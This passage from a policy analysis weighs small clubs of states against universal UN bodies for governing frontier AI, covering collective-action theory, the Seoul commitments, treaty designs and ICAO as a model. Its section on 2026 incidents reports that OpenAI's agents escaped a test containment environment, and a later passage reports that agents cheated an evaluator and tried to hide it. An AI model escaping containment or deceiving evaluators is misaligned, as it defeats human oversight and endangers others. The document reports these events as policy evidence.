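Company pledges give a rough count of the host states. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024), and four more signed later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all 20. Eleven are American (counting London-based Google DeepMind with its parent company), three are Chinese, two each are from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each is from Canada and France.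 These six countries make up about 3% of the UN's membership.

The list is only a proxy for the companies racing to build the most capable models. Some signatories, such as IBM and Samsung, are not in that race, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing. Still, there is little doubt that only a small number of companies and their home governments can slow AI down. Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's Scientific Panel, makes this point in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026).

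This supports working through a smaller club, but not the G7, because seven of the 20 companies are based outside it. A club of the countries where all 20 are based would have to include China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and its members would disagree about far more than G7 members do.

Some states matter even though they host no leading AI developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that checking compliance will probably require international cooperation, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. That supply chain includes the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan, which manufactures most of those chips. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, so even a universal UN body would leave out one of the most useful participants.

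### Olson on small groups

The usual source for the claim that small groups do better is Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson studied goods that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to pay. A member will pay for such a good alone if its own benefit is greater than the full cost.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a set of safeguards costs $10 billion and is worth $50 billion to the group as a whole. A member will pay for them alone if its share of that benefit is more than 20%, or $10 billion.

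| Group | Gain to the largest member | Will it pay alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 equal states | $12.5 billion | Yes |
| 10 equal states | $5 billion | No |
| 193 equal states | $0.26 billion | No |
| 193 states, one of which gets 30% of the gain | $15 billion | Yes |

The last row matters most for AI, because the states are so unequal. Olson thought unequal groups were more likely to provide a common good, with the largest member contributing more than its share. A large membership is therefore no obstacle if one or two members have enough at stake. But the United States currently puts a low value on international safeguards, even though it would gain a great deal from preventing an AI catastrophe.

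Olson also did not recommend keeping others out. He distinguished goods that members have to divide from goods that another user does not diminish. Groups that seek the second kind usually welcome newcomers, who may help provide them. Better methods for testing AI models are a good of this kind, since Kenya can use a test without taking anything away from Japan.

A slowdown in frontier development is more like his other case, a cartel of firms that limit output to raise the price. A firm that stays outside can expand and take the cartel's customers, so the cartel needs nearly every producer, and each of them can demand large concessions for joining. By this logic, an agreement to slow down needs all the leading developers but gains little at first from including states that have none.

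The sociologist Pamela Oliver disputes the general rule about size. She points out that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that empirical studies often find them more active. She suspects that the theory is wrong where it conflicts with the evidence.

### Depth and breadth

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known argument that large memberships produce weak terms, in a 1998 article on how multilateral agreements evolve. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains it with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. He numbers them from 1, which wants the least pollution, to 11, which wants the most, and lets a majority set a single limit for all members. If all eleven join, the limit is the one state 6 prefers. If only states 1 to 5 join, it is the much stricter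 one state 3 prefers. Downs and his co-authors concluded that agreements that start small tend to become deeper, and that founders should admit reluctant states only as they become more willing.

Gilligan replies that the result depends on giving every member the same limit, which treaties often don't do. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases both left countries at different levels of emissions. He sees no reason for two committed states that have agreed to pollute very little to pollute more when a third state joins, because the third state wants a loose limit for itself and gains nothing if the other two loosen theirs.

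His numerical example has five states. Four would each choose a pollution level of 1 if left alone, and the fifth would choose 2. Each wants the others to pollute as little as possible. One of the four proposes a treaty that sets a separate limit for each member and needs every invited state's agreement.

| | No treaty | Treaty among the four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
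| Each of the other three | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| The reluctant state | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The three ordinary members cut more deeply when the reluctant fifth state joins, because they gain from its reduction from 2 to 1.34. The proposer uses part of that gain to ask more of them and keeps a little for itself.

Gilligan acknowledges that the fifth state in his model would be better off outside the agreement, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making any. It joins only because he assumes that one refusal sends every state back to negotiations. He also notes that the trade-off between wider membership and stronger action remains when the purpose of an agreement is a single common policy, as with Europe's shared currency.

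Some AI rules, such as a format for incident reports, are useful mainly because everyone uses the same ones. But governments can set different requirements for testing models before release or protecting them from theft, and still benefit from each other's rules.

A rule can also be the same for every state but bind only a few. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and Scholefield and colleagues find that most proposals for international agreements also use a computing threshold, many of them a lower one. A state with no such model could sign without changing anything at home, and the rule would apply automatically once a developer there trained one. The threshold would need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues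 review would have governments revise it every year, while other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. A body of 193 states would struggle to agree on changes that often.

Later research also suggests that the trade-off is less general than it first seemed. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it appears in a group of states' first agreement but should be absent from follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, object that "depth" combines several things. An AI agreement could be very specific about which dangers to test for but have no means of enforcement, as is roughly the case with the G7's code.

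Tailored obligations take more work to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier observe in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement wastes incentives, because it makes the same offer to states with different compliance costs, while separate agreements multiply the bargaining. If every pair of UN members made its own deal on AI, there would be 18,528 deals, compared with 15 among six host states.

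### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to combine an agreement's depth and coverage into one score. *Depth* is the strictest safeguard that every member accepts, rated from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest anyone has proposed). *Coverage* is the share of the world's frontier development that takes place under the agreement. *Effect* is depth multiplied by coverage.

| Agreement | Depth | Coverage | Effect |
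|---|---|---|---|
| Club of willing host states | 6 | 60% | 3.6 |
| The same club after half the covered development moves outside | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |
| The club plus one reluctant state with major developers | 4 | 95% | 3.8 |
| Universal agreement with one rule for all | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |

Admitting the reluctant state lowers depth by two points but still raises the effect slightly, because it brings in another 35% of frontier development. Admitting everyone else lowers depth by three more points and adds only 5%. On these numbers, including the developers matters much more than including every state.

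The larger club has only a slim advantage over the original. If the reluctant state insisted on a depth below about 3.8, the original club would do better without it. The original club would also stay ahead of the universal agreement until it lost about 72% of the development it covers, when its effect would fall to 1.

Gilligan's argument changes the ranking. Suppose all states join one agreement in which the willing hosts accept a depth of 6, the reluctant one accepts 4 and the rest accept 1. The effect is 60% of 6 plus 35% of 4 plus 5% of 1, or 5.05, higher than any effect in the table. But different rules also give companies a reason to move to states with weaker ones. If half the development in the willing states moved to countries with a depth of 1, the effect would drop to 3.55, slightly below the effect of the larger club with its single rule.

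The formula assumes that risk falls in proportion to coverage, which is doubtful for some dangers. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs only one sufficiently capable model with weak safeguards. If safety depends on the laxest developer, both clubs score 0, because some development remains outside them, and the universal agreement scores 1. Universal membership would then be better even with weak terms, provided that a depth of 1 did some good.

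The laxest developer matters less the further behind it is. If models outside the agreement are two years behind the club's, the club gains two years to prepare defences, but it gains very little time if anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best.

### What the clubs have delivered

The companies' Seoul commitments are the easiest to check. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks in advance, keep risks below them, and be appropriately open with outsiders, including governments. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025.

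According to METR's list, 12 of the 20 had published one by December 2025, ten months after that deadline, and six had not. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
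| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, so the pledge covered less of the world's AI development than its list of signatories suggested. This is only weak evidence that the Chinese government's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement made a difference, because three companies are a small sample and France's Mistral had not published a framework either, though the French government had joined both Seoul texts.

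Publishing a framework is also much easier than following one. METR, which compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance. When researchers scored the companies' frameworks against risk-management criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the best scored 34% and the median was 18%, partly because many of the promises were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. Companies can rewrite the documents when they like. Google DeepMind's was already in its third version when METR compiled *Common Elements*.

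The summits' other lasting product is a scientific report. Governments asked for it at Bletchley in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version six months later and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on frontier risks. Bengio and colleagues explain this partly as a way to complement the UN's Scientific Panel, which covers the broader concerns, so the existence of a universal body helped narrow the club's agenda.

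More than 30 governments and international organisations nominated advisers for the second edition. The countries it names include China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not the United States. So the summits' most technical product had fairly wide membership but shared the UN's weakness, a lack of US support.

The network of testing institutes has run joint exercises since its first meeting in November 2024. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and AI agents' handling of fraud, private data and cybersecurity. Ten members can do this work because they only have to agree on a method. But the exercises used models that were already available, so they gave governments no say over whether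 a company should release a new one.

About 20 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published reports in 2025 under the OECD's scheme for the G7 code. They answer a common questionnaire, which makes their practices easier to compare, but no inspector checks their answers.

The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these products that can legally bind states, and it has been among the slowest. Negotiations took about two years. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members, and no country ratified it in the year after it opened for signature in September 2024.

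The negotiators also used a version of Gilligan's solution by letting each party choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or to deal with those companies through other suitable measures. This made it easier for the United States to sign under President Biden, but it also loosened the commitment on the companies that build frontier AI.

### How long the UN took

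Secretary-General Guterres convened a UN advisory body on AI in October 2023, but the UN did not hold the first Global Dialogue until July 2026. Several clubs produced something much sooner.

| Forum | Start | Product | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process | May 2023 | Code of conduct, October 2023 | 5 months |
| AI summits | November 2023 | Company commitments, May 2024 | 6 months |
| Scientific report from the summits | November 2023 | Interim report, May 2024 | 6 months |
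| Council of Europe | April 2022 | Text of a treaty, May 2024 | 25 months |
| UN Scientific Panel | September 2024 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 22 months |
| UN Global Dialogue | October 2023 | First meeting, July 2026 | 33 months |

The two scientific reports make the fairest comparison, because they are similar and Bengio helped to lead both. The summit governments took six months to produce an interim report, and the UN took 22 months to produce a preliminary one. The UN spent most of the extra time negotiating the Panel's terms and appointing its members. Once the 40 experts were in place, in February 2026, they produced the report in less than five months.

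The number of members explains only part of the difference in the table. The Council of Europe has less than a quarter of the UN's members but took over two years because it was writing law. The UN was quick when governments did not have to negotiate. Its advisory body published an interim report about two months after it was set up.

The clubs also gained less from their speed than they might have. The G7 agreed its code of conduct in five months, but the OECD took another 16 months to open the scheme for reporting on it.

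The first Dialogue formally ended on 8 September 2026, when the Co-Chairs released a summary. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) accepts much of the critics' case. It argues that inclusiveness gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it harder for members to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Members came closest to agreement on protecting children and closing divides, which supports this argument because almost nobody objects to either goal.

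That is some evidence that a universal body agrees on weak terms more easily than strong ones, but it is little evidence of whether a smaller club would have agreed on strong terms. The much smaller group of leaders who signed the Seoul declaration did not accept any binding limit on frontier AI either.

### Responses to the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July gave every forum the same reason to act. By December 2026, forums of very different sizes had responded.

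| Forum | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | A brief on loss of control, 21 September | Evidence, with no recommendations |
| UN Security Council (15 members) | A meeting of ministers, 23 September | No agreement |
| United States and China | A channel for AI incidents, September | A mechanism for two governments |
| Summit in Barbados, held with the UN | A call for talks on managing AI risks, November | A request to UN members |

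The smallest forum produced the only new mechanism, as the argument for clubs predicts, but it was no faster than the others. The Panel published its brief ten weeks after the attack, and the Council met in the same week that the two presidents announced their channel. The channel shows what two rivals can do when both fear the same accident, but two governments are unusually few, so it is weaker evidence for clubs of seven or ten.

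Neither of the established clubs had a regular leaders' meeting in the five months after the attack. G7 leaders had met in June, and the next AI summit was due in 2027. Officials can work between summits, but governments usually wait for one to issue a joint declaration.

This attack happened during a test, because OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them. The testing institutes had practised testing agents' cyber skills a year earlier, but more tests of that kind would not have prevented the attack. The missing safeguard was a binding rule on how companies contain agents during tests, which neither the clubs nor the UN had.

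The UN is unlikely to fill that gap soon. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that the summer's events add political pressure but probably won't change anything material at the UN in the short run. Its structure is fixed until the review in 2027 or 2028. He added that any member can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time, as the United States and China did in 2024. He also said the OECD and the G7 could put pressure on companies.

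He expects the leading laboratories to pay the UN more attention, and criticises them for calling on governments to unite while failing to "show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI. However, staff of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia do sit on a commission that the International Telecommunication Union launched around the Geneva meeting. The commission's first call for action covered trust, access and practical uses of AI, which are closer to the Dialogue's agenda than to the Panel's brief.

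### Voluntary rules and the states outside

One objection to clubs is that their rules have been no more binding than the UN's. Scholefield and colleagues describe most existing efforts, in both clubs and universal bodies, as voluntary commitments or broad principles. Bengio said at the time of the Seoul summit that formal regulation would have to back up the companies' promises, according to Computer Weekly. Two years later, he and his colleagues still found that most risk management was voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

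This reply is right about legal force but overlooks a difference in precision. The Seoul signatories promised a specific action by a set date, so METR could publish the names of those that had not done it. Nobody could draw up such a list for the General Assembly's request that states promote safe AI, or for the Dialogue's areas of convergence. Legislators can also copy a precise promise more easily. The clubs' commitments have been deeper in that sense, which is probably the most one can claim for them.

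Even so, the summits' small size may not explain the precise promises they obtained, because those came from companies, which did not need the consent of 193 governments or even of the governments in the room. A UN meeting could in principle collect such pledges too, though the companies have shown less interest in attending one.

The excluded states are a more serious problem for the argument, at least in the long run. They could weaken a club's rules by attracting developers or by building up their own. Moving is harder than the example above suggests, because an American company that builds a data centre in the Gulf remains subject to American law and needs chips whose export the United States controls. The bigger risk is a new developer in a country that never accepted the rules. Two of the Seoul signatories are already based in the United Arab Emirates, and one of them had published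 no framework by December 2025.

A state that dislikes a club's rules may also refuse to follow them, as India and Pakistan did when they built nuclear weapons despite the suppliers' controls. The same could happen in AI if a club wrote its rules before asking China to sign.

The Montreal Protocol suggests how a club can deal with this. When it came into force in 1989, it had 29 member states and the European Community, which accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, according to Gilligan. That is close to the larger club in the worked example. The founders began without every country but let others join later, and they gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply. Every UN member eventually joined. Ozone was an easier case in one respect, because manufacturers soon had substitutes to sell, whereas a company that slows its AI research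 has no substitute to offer its investors.

Wide membership has few of these drawbacks when the task is detecting incidents. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks governments should regulate nationally or regionally where they can and leave cross-border problems to the UN. She suggests that countries share information on AI incidents instead of each building its own monitoring system. A government with no developers in its country gives up little by agreeing to report incidents, so including it need not weaken the terms for the others. It may also be the first to notice an incident, as the one in Australia in June suggests, since none of the companies on METR's list is based there.

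## Arrangements that combine small groups with universal membership

Governments can use forums of different sizes for different tasks. They could collect incident reports from all states, for example, and leave limits on frontier development to the few states that host the developers. Diplomats and researchers have proposed four main designs of this kind.

| Design | Who sets the risk agenda | Whom it binds | How others join | Where it can fail |
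|---|---|---|---|---|
| A club writes rules first and opens later | The founders | Members, and in practice outsiders who need their markets or chips | By meeting the founders' rules | A major power stays out and builds its own bloc |
| A universal body sets aims and developer states negotiate safeguards | All states choose the aims; developer states choose the details | The developer states | By signing the finished text | Developer states ignore the aims |
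| Separate forums handle separate risks and share evidence | Each forum, for its own subject | Often nobody, legally | One forum at a time | A danger falls between two forums |
| A framework convention comes first and stricter protocols later | All parties at first, then those willing to negotiate each protocol | All parties loosely, protocol members strictly | By ratifying the convention, then any protocol | The protocols come late, or developer states refuse them |

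### A club that writes the rules first

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a small group, either the states at the frontier of AI or allies with relevant expertise, might have to deal with urgent risks first. A club of allies can decide more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Ho and colleagues did not know which procedures would make such a body both effective and legitimate.

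The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, is a partly encouraging precedent. It has only about 40 members, but many other states follow its standards because, as Ho and colleagues note, they think doing so is in their own interest. The Task Force also publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and being listed can make it harder for a country's banks to do business abroad.

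Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would use trade to put similar pressure on outsiders. Their plan has four steps:

1. States create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks each country's regulation and certifies the country, not its companies.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and may stop selling them advanced chips.
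4. After a delay, a country has to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

In the last step, a government that failed to enforce the bans would lose its own access to the other members' markets. This deals with a common weakness of sanctions, that each government would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them.

Trager, Kreps and Harack, three of the plan's designers, suggest in their summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major players could start it. Whether others would follow depends on how much the founders buy from them. In an invented example, three outside states each earn $20 billion a year from exports that contain AI. The founders account for 20% of those earnings, and each new member adds another 10 percentage points.

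| State | Yearly cost of meeting the standards | Share of earnings that comes from members | Yearly loss if it stays out | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 billion | 20% | $4 billion | Yes |
| B | $5 billion | 30% | $6 billion | Yes |
| C | $9 billion | 40% | $8 billion | No |

B joins only because A did. C would join too if members also withheld chips worth more than $1 billion a year to it. But if the founders had accounted for only 14% of earnings, A would have lost $2.8 billion by staying out, which is less than the cost of joining, so the club would not have grown. The example also assumes that C cannot retaliate, though a state the size of China could close its own market to members or make its own chips.

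Trager and colleagues would give states without frontier developers seats on the board, and the organisation could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do it. National regulators would deal with the companies, so states with leading developers would not have to reveal their secrets to foreign inspectors. Customs officers would have a harder job, because almost any product may soon contain something that a foreign AI system designed or wrote.

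In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes developing the network of testing institutes into an international agency and letting only the countries it certifies import the most advanced chips. He points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, which makes chips easier to control. His plan depends on frontier AI continuing to require enormous amounts of computing power, and he expects it to take years or decades.

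An arrangement that used export controls as the incentive for China to join would rely on one of the policies China most resents. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese institutions largely wrote, proposes a system centred on the UN instead. The paper, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, argues that export controls have not stopped the spread of AI and leave less room for cooperation.

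Technology executives proposed a club of this kind to G7 leaders in June 2026. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said governments and companies were coming together around a forum where democratic countries could work on standards. He hoped this would help those countries keep their access to frontier models. The executives wanted the United States to lead the forum and China to be left out, the financial news site PYMNTS reported.

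Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. But China belongs to that board. Without China, an AI forum would have no say over Chinese developers, some of whom release models that anyone can download.

### UN aims and talks among developer states

No government has proposed the second design in full, but Finland and Norway have come close. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal at the UN. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

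- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

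The second request and a promise not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits address the fear that safety rules will become a way to restrict access.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed the appeal by its launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as the president of the European Commission. More than 30 countries later backed it, according to the newsletter Regroup Playbook.

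The United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. Of the 20 companies that made safety commitments at or after the Seoul summit, only three are based in countries whose leaders signed at the start, one in Canada and two in the United Arab Emirates. The signatories could show that concern about frontier risks extends well beyond the G7, but they could not regulate most of the companies that worry them. Their appeal is not binding and leaves the thresholds undefined.

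The two organisers are flexible about the forum. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a body within the UN like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea just because it came under the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take it up because they are more focused.

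The G20 is the better candidate of the two. Its members host 18 of the 20 companies, and the other two are based in the United Arab Emirates. Its members also include India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union, which would probably insist on discussing access to AI. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will put AI at the centre of the British G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global principles and standards. However, the G20 works by consensus, so Washington could block anything that looked like global regulation.

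Secretary-General Guterres supported the Finnish and Norwegian appeal on the day it launched, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In Barbados that November, he asked UN members to agree by 2027 on a framework for managing AI risks that includes independent and credible oversight, The Brussels Times reported. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the agreement.

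In 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted five principles for what became the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and asked a committee of 18 nations to negotiate it. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired the committee and wrote most of the text. The Assembly had asked for a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the non-nuclear states got a promise of disarmament talks, though without a timetable. France boycotted the committee, Communist China was not yet in the UN, and neither joined the treaty until 1992. A universal body can therefore influence what powerful states write into a treaty, even though it cannot make all of them take part.

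### Separate forums that share evidence

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick predict that governments will create several institutions for different functions instead of a single organisation. Kerry and colleagues also prefer a network, and would involve as many participants in each task as it needs to succeed. Strengthening existing forums would also spare governments a long fight over who controls a new one. Cihon and colleagues are less sure that a network is better, because they think that depends on how well governments would design a central body.

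The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) shows how one part of such a system could work. In July 2026, with the support of 54 governments, it launched a group on how people and AI agents can prove their identity. ITU members had already increased their security projects on AI agents from 8 to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Twenty-nine of the 42 national delegations at the security group's June meeting came from countries that the World Bank serves. These delegates were working on how to monitor and suspend AI agents, so a universal body with many developing countries taking part can address a subject close to loss of control. The narrow, technical remit probably helped. But the ITU can only specify how an agent should identify itself, and governments still have to make companies follow the specification.

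A division of labour like this works only if the forums agree on the facts. Ho and colleagues doubted in 2023 that a scientific commission with broad political representation could build a consensus on advanced AI, because there was so little research to assess, whereas a recent climate assessment had drawn on 14,000 papers. The members of the UN's Scientific Panel, who come from many countries, have since agreed on a report that discusses loss of control at length. This is only a partial test, because they serve in a personal capacity. Nobody has yet tested whether governments could approve such a report line by line, as they do with summaries of climate science.

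An episode in June 2026 shows how a question could be left with no forum able to decide it. After someone reported a way around a safeguard, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days. Under this design, the testing institutes would examine the safeguard, the ITU would work on the missing identity checks, and the Global Dialogue would hear complaints from countries that had lost access, but none of the three could decide whether the shutdown was justified.

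### A framework convention with stricter protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims, schedules regular meetings and perhaps requires states to report. States that ratify it then negotiate protocols with specific obligations, and each state can accept or refuse each protocol. Governments that are ready to limit frontier AI can do so without waiting for the others, which can still join the discussion.

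Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards five days after the launch of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. He pointed to the ITU for technical standards and the IAEA for verification, and said the main obstacle was that countries don't trust one another. He would therefore start with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports, which require less trust than a limit on development. President Erdoğan of Türkiye had called for a UN convention on AI a few days earlier and said a common legal framework was long overdue. Singapore's plan is a more useful guide to what governments might negotiate, because it includes a first step and names bodies that could carry it out.

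Legislators have also taken up the idea. According to Biometric Update, 58 of them from 36 countries had signed a declaration by Parliamentarians for Global Action by 23 November, asking the General Assembly to start negotiations. They argue that countries without major AI companies use frontier models in public services and infrastructure but have no say in how those companies build or release them. The signatories do not speak for their governments. Biometric Update also says a convention would have to settle whether one country must accept another's test results and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers.

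*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024), describes what the stricter rules might contain. Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems whose risk exceeded a "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop systems above a higher, "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. Scholefield and colleagues, who review this plan, recommend their own treaty, which would let an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits and pause development that was too risky. A small group of experts would therefore apply rules that a much larger group of states had accepted.

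Any numerical limit should go in a protocol or annex that governments can revise easily. If they wrote it into the convention itself, they might have to ratify a new limit every time the technology changed. Trager and colleagues proposed oversight of models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations. OpenAI had used about 20 times as much to train GPT-4, which it released several months before they published their proposal. Another treaty proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would prohibit development above 2.5 × 10^25 operations, only about 25% more than GPT-4 used.

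The time between a framework convention and its protocol taking effect varies greatly. Governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, and the Montreal Protocol came into force in January 1989, less than four years later. They adopted the climate convention in May 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol did not come into force until February 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Even the ozone timetable looks slow for AI. By the Scientific Panel's slower estimate, the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles every seven months. If that continued, it would double six times in the period that separated the ozone convention from the protocol's entry into force.

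The order in which the parties negotiated protocols would determine which AI risks they addressed first. If they needed consensus to open talks on a protocol, they would probably start with incident reports or children's safety, which few governments oppose. If a majority could decide, developing states might put capacity-building first. The parties could therefore spend the convention's early years on issues other than the frontier risks its supporters had used to justify it.

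### Civil aviation as a model

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states, but a much smaller body writes its technical standards. It works like this:

1. All members meet in an Assembly at least once every three years and elect a Council of 36 states.
2. They have to give adequate representation to the states most important in air transport, the states that contribute most to air navigation, and every major region.
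3. The Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, which takes 24 members.
4. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states, currently 97, register their disapproval.
5. A state that cannot comply has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gains speed by having a small council adopt standards and by counting members that don't object as consenting. States making up 12% of the membership can adopt a standard, and just over half of all members must object to stop it, whereas under strict consensus one state could. All members can still elect different states to the council. The drawback is that any state can declare an exception to a standard.

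An AI organisation with the same rules might reserve seats for states with leading developers, for states that supply chips or data centres, and for otherwise unrepresented regions. A majority of states without AI companies could not simply outvote the states with leading developers, but those states could not choose the council alone.

Regroup Playbook recommends ICAO as a model and describes how it began. Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944. The United States had the strongest aircraft industry and wanted open skies, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The delegates never really settled this dispute and left most questions of market access to deals between pairs of countries. Meanwhile, subcommittees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. ICAO's standards have since grown to fill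 19 technical annexes, which national regulators enforce.

The newsletter suggests the same split for AI. All states would work on common safety rules, and smaller groups would deal with export controls and access to computing power. But this would remove the AI divide, the subject that most developing states care about, from the universal body. Delegates at Chicago agreed on safety more easily because they set the economic questions aside, but doing the same for AI might lose the universal body the support of the G77.

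Governments can also control foreign aircraft more easily than foreign AI. An aircraft has to land somewhere, and the government there can refuse it. Ho and colleagues compare this to a ban on AI from uncertified countries. But people can use a foreign model over the internet, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

Testing is another difficulty. Aviation regulators can certify an aircraft design after engineers test it against known hazards, but Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify an AI system as safe, according to Scholefield and colleagues. An AI council could still standardise test methods and incident reports, but it would have much less basis for deciding which models to allow.

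ICAO's practice of separating accident investigation from blame may be the easiest part to copy. Pilots and airlines can report honest mistakes without fear that their reports will be used against them in court, although regulators still punish gross negligence. AI companies might report more incidents under similar rules. They would have less incentive to report than airlines do, because AI incidents can be easier to hide than plane crashes. OpenAI's agents, for example, cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it from the company.

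The biggest difference between aviation and AI may be what the leading power wants. In 1944 the United States needed access to other countries' airspace and airports, so it had a reason to negotiate. American AI companies can already sell to most of the world without a treaty. ICAO was also able to work for decades without the Soviet Union, which stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined only in 1970. An AI organisation without the United States or China would be missing a large share of the developers it was meant to oversee.

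### Meetings planned for 2026 and 2027

Governments have several chances to take up these proposals in the next year.

| Date | Meeting | Purpose or theme |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Informal plenary of the UN General Assembly on responsible AI | Political support for the next Global Dialogue |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Discussion informed by the Scientific Panel's next annual report |
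| 21–22 June 2027 | Fifth AI summit, Geneva | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
| During 2027 | British G20 presidency | One set of global principles and standards |

None of these meetings has a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The December plenary is informal, so supporters of a convention would still need a General Assembly resolution to open talks. The Global Dialogue will run back to back with a UN forum on science and technology for development, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This saves delegates a journey and will probably bring more officials who work on development than on security.

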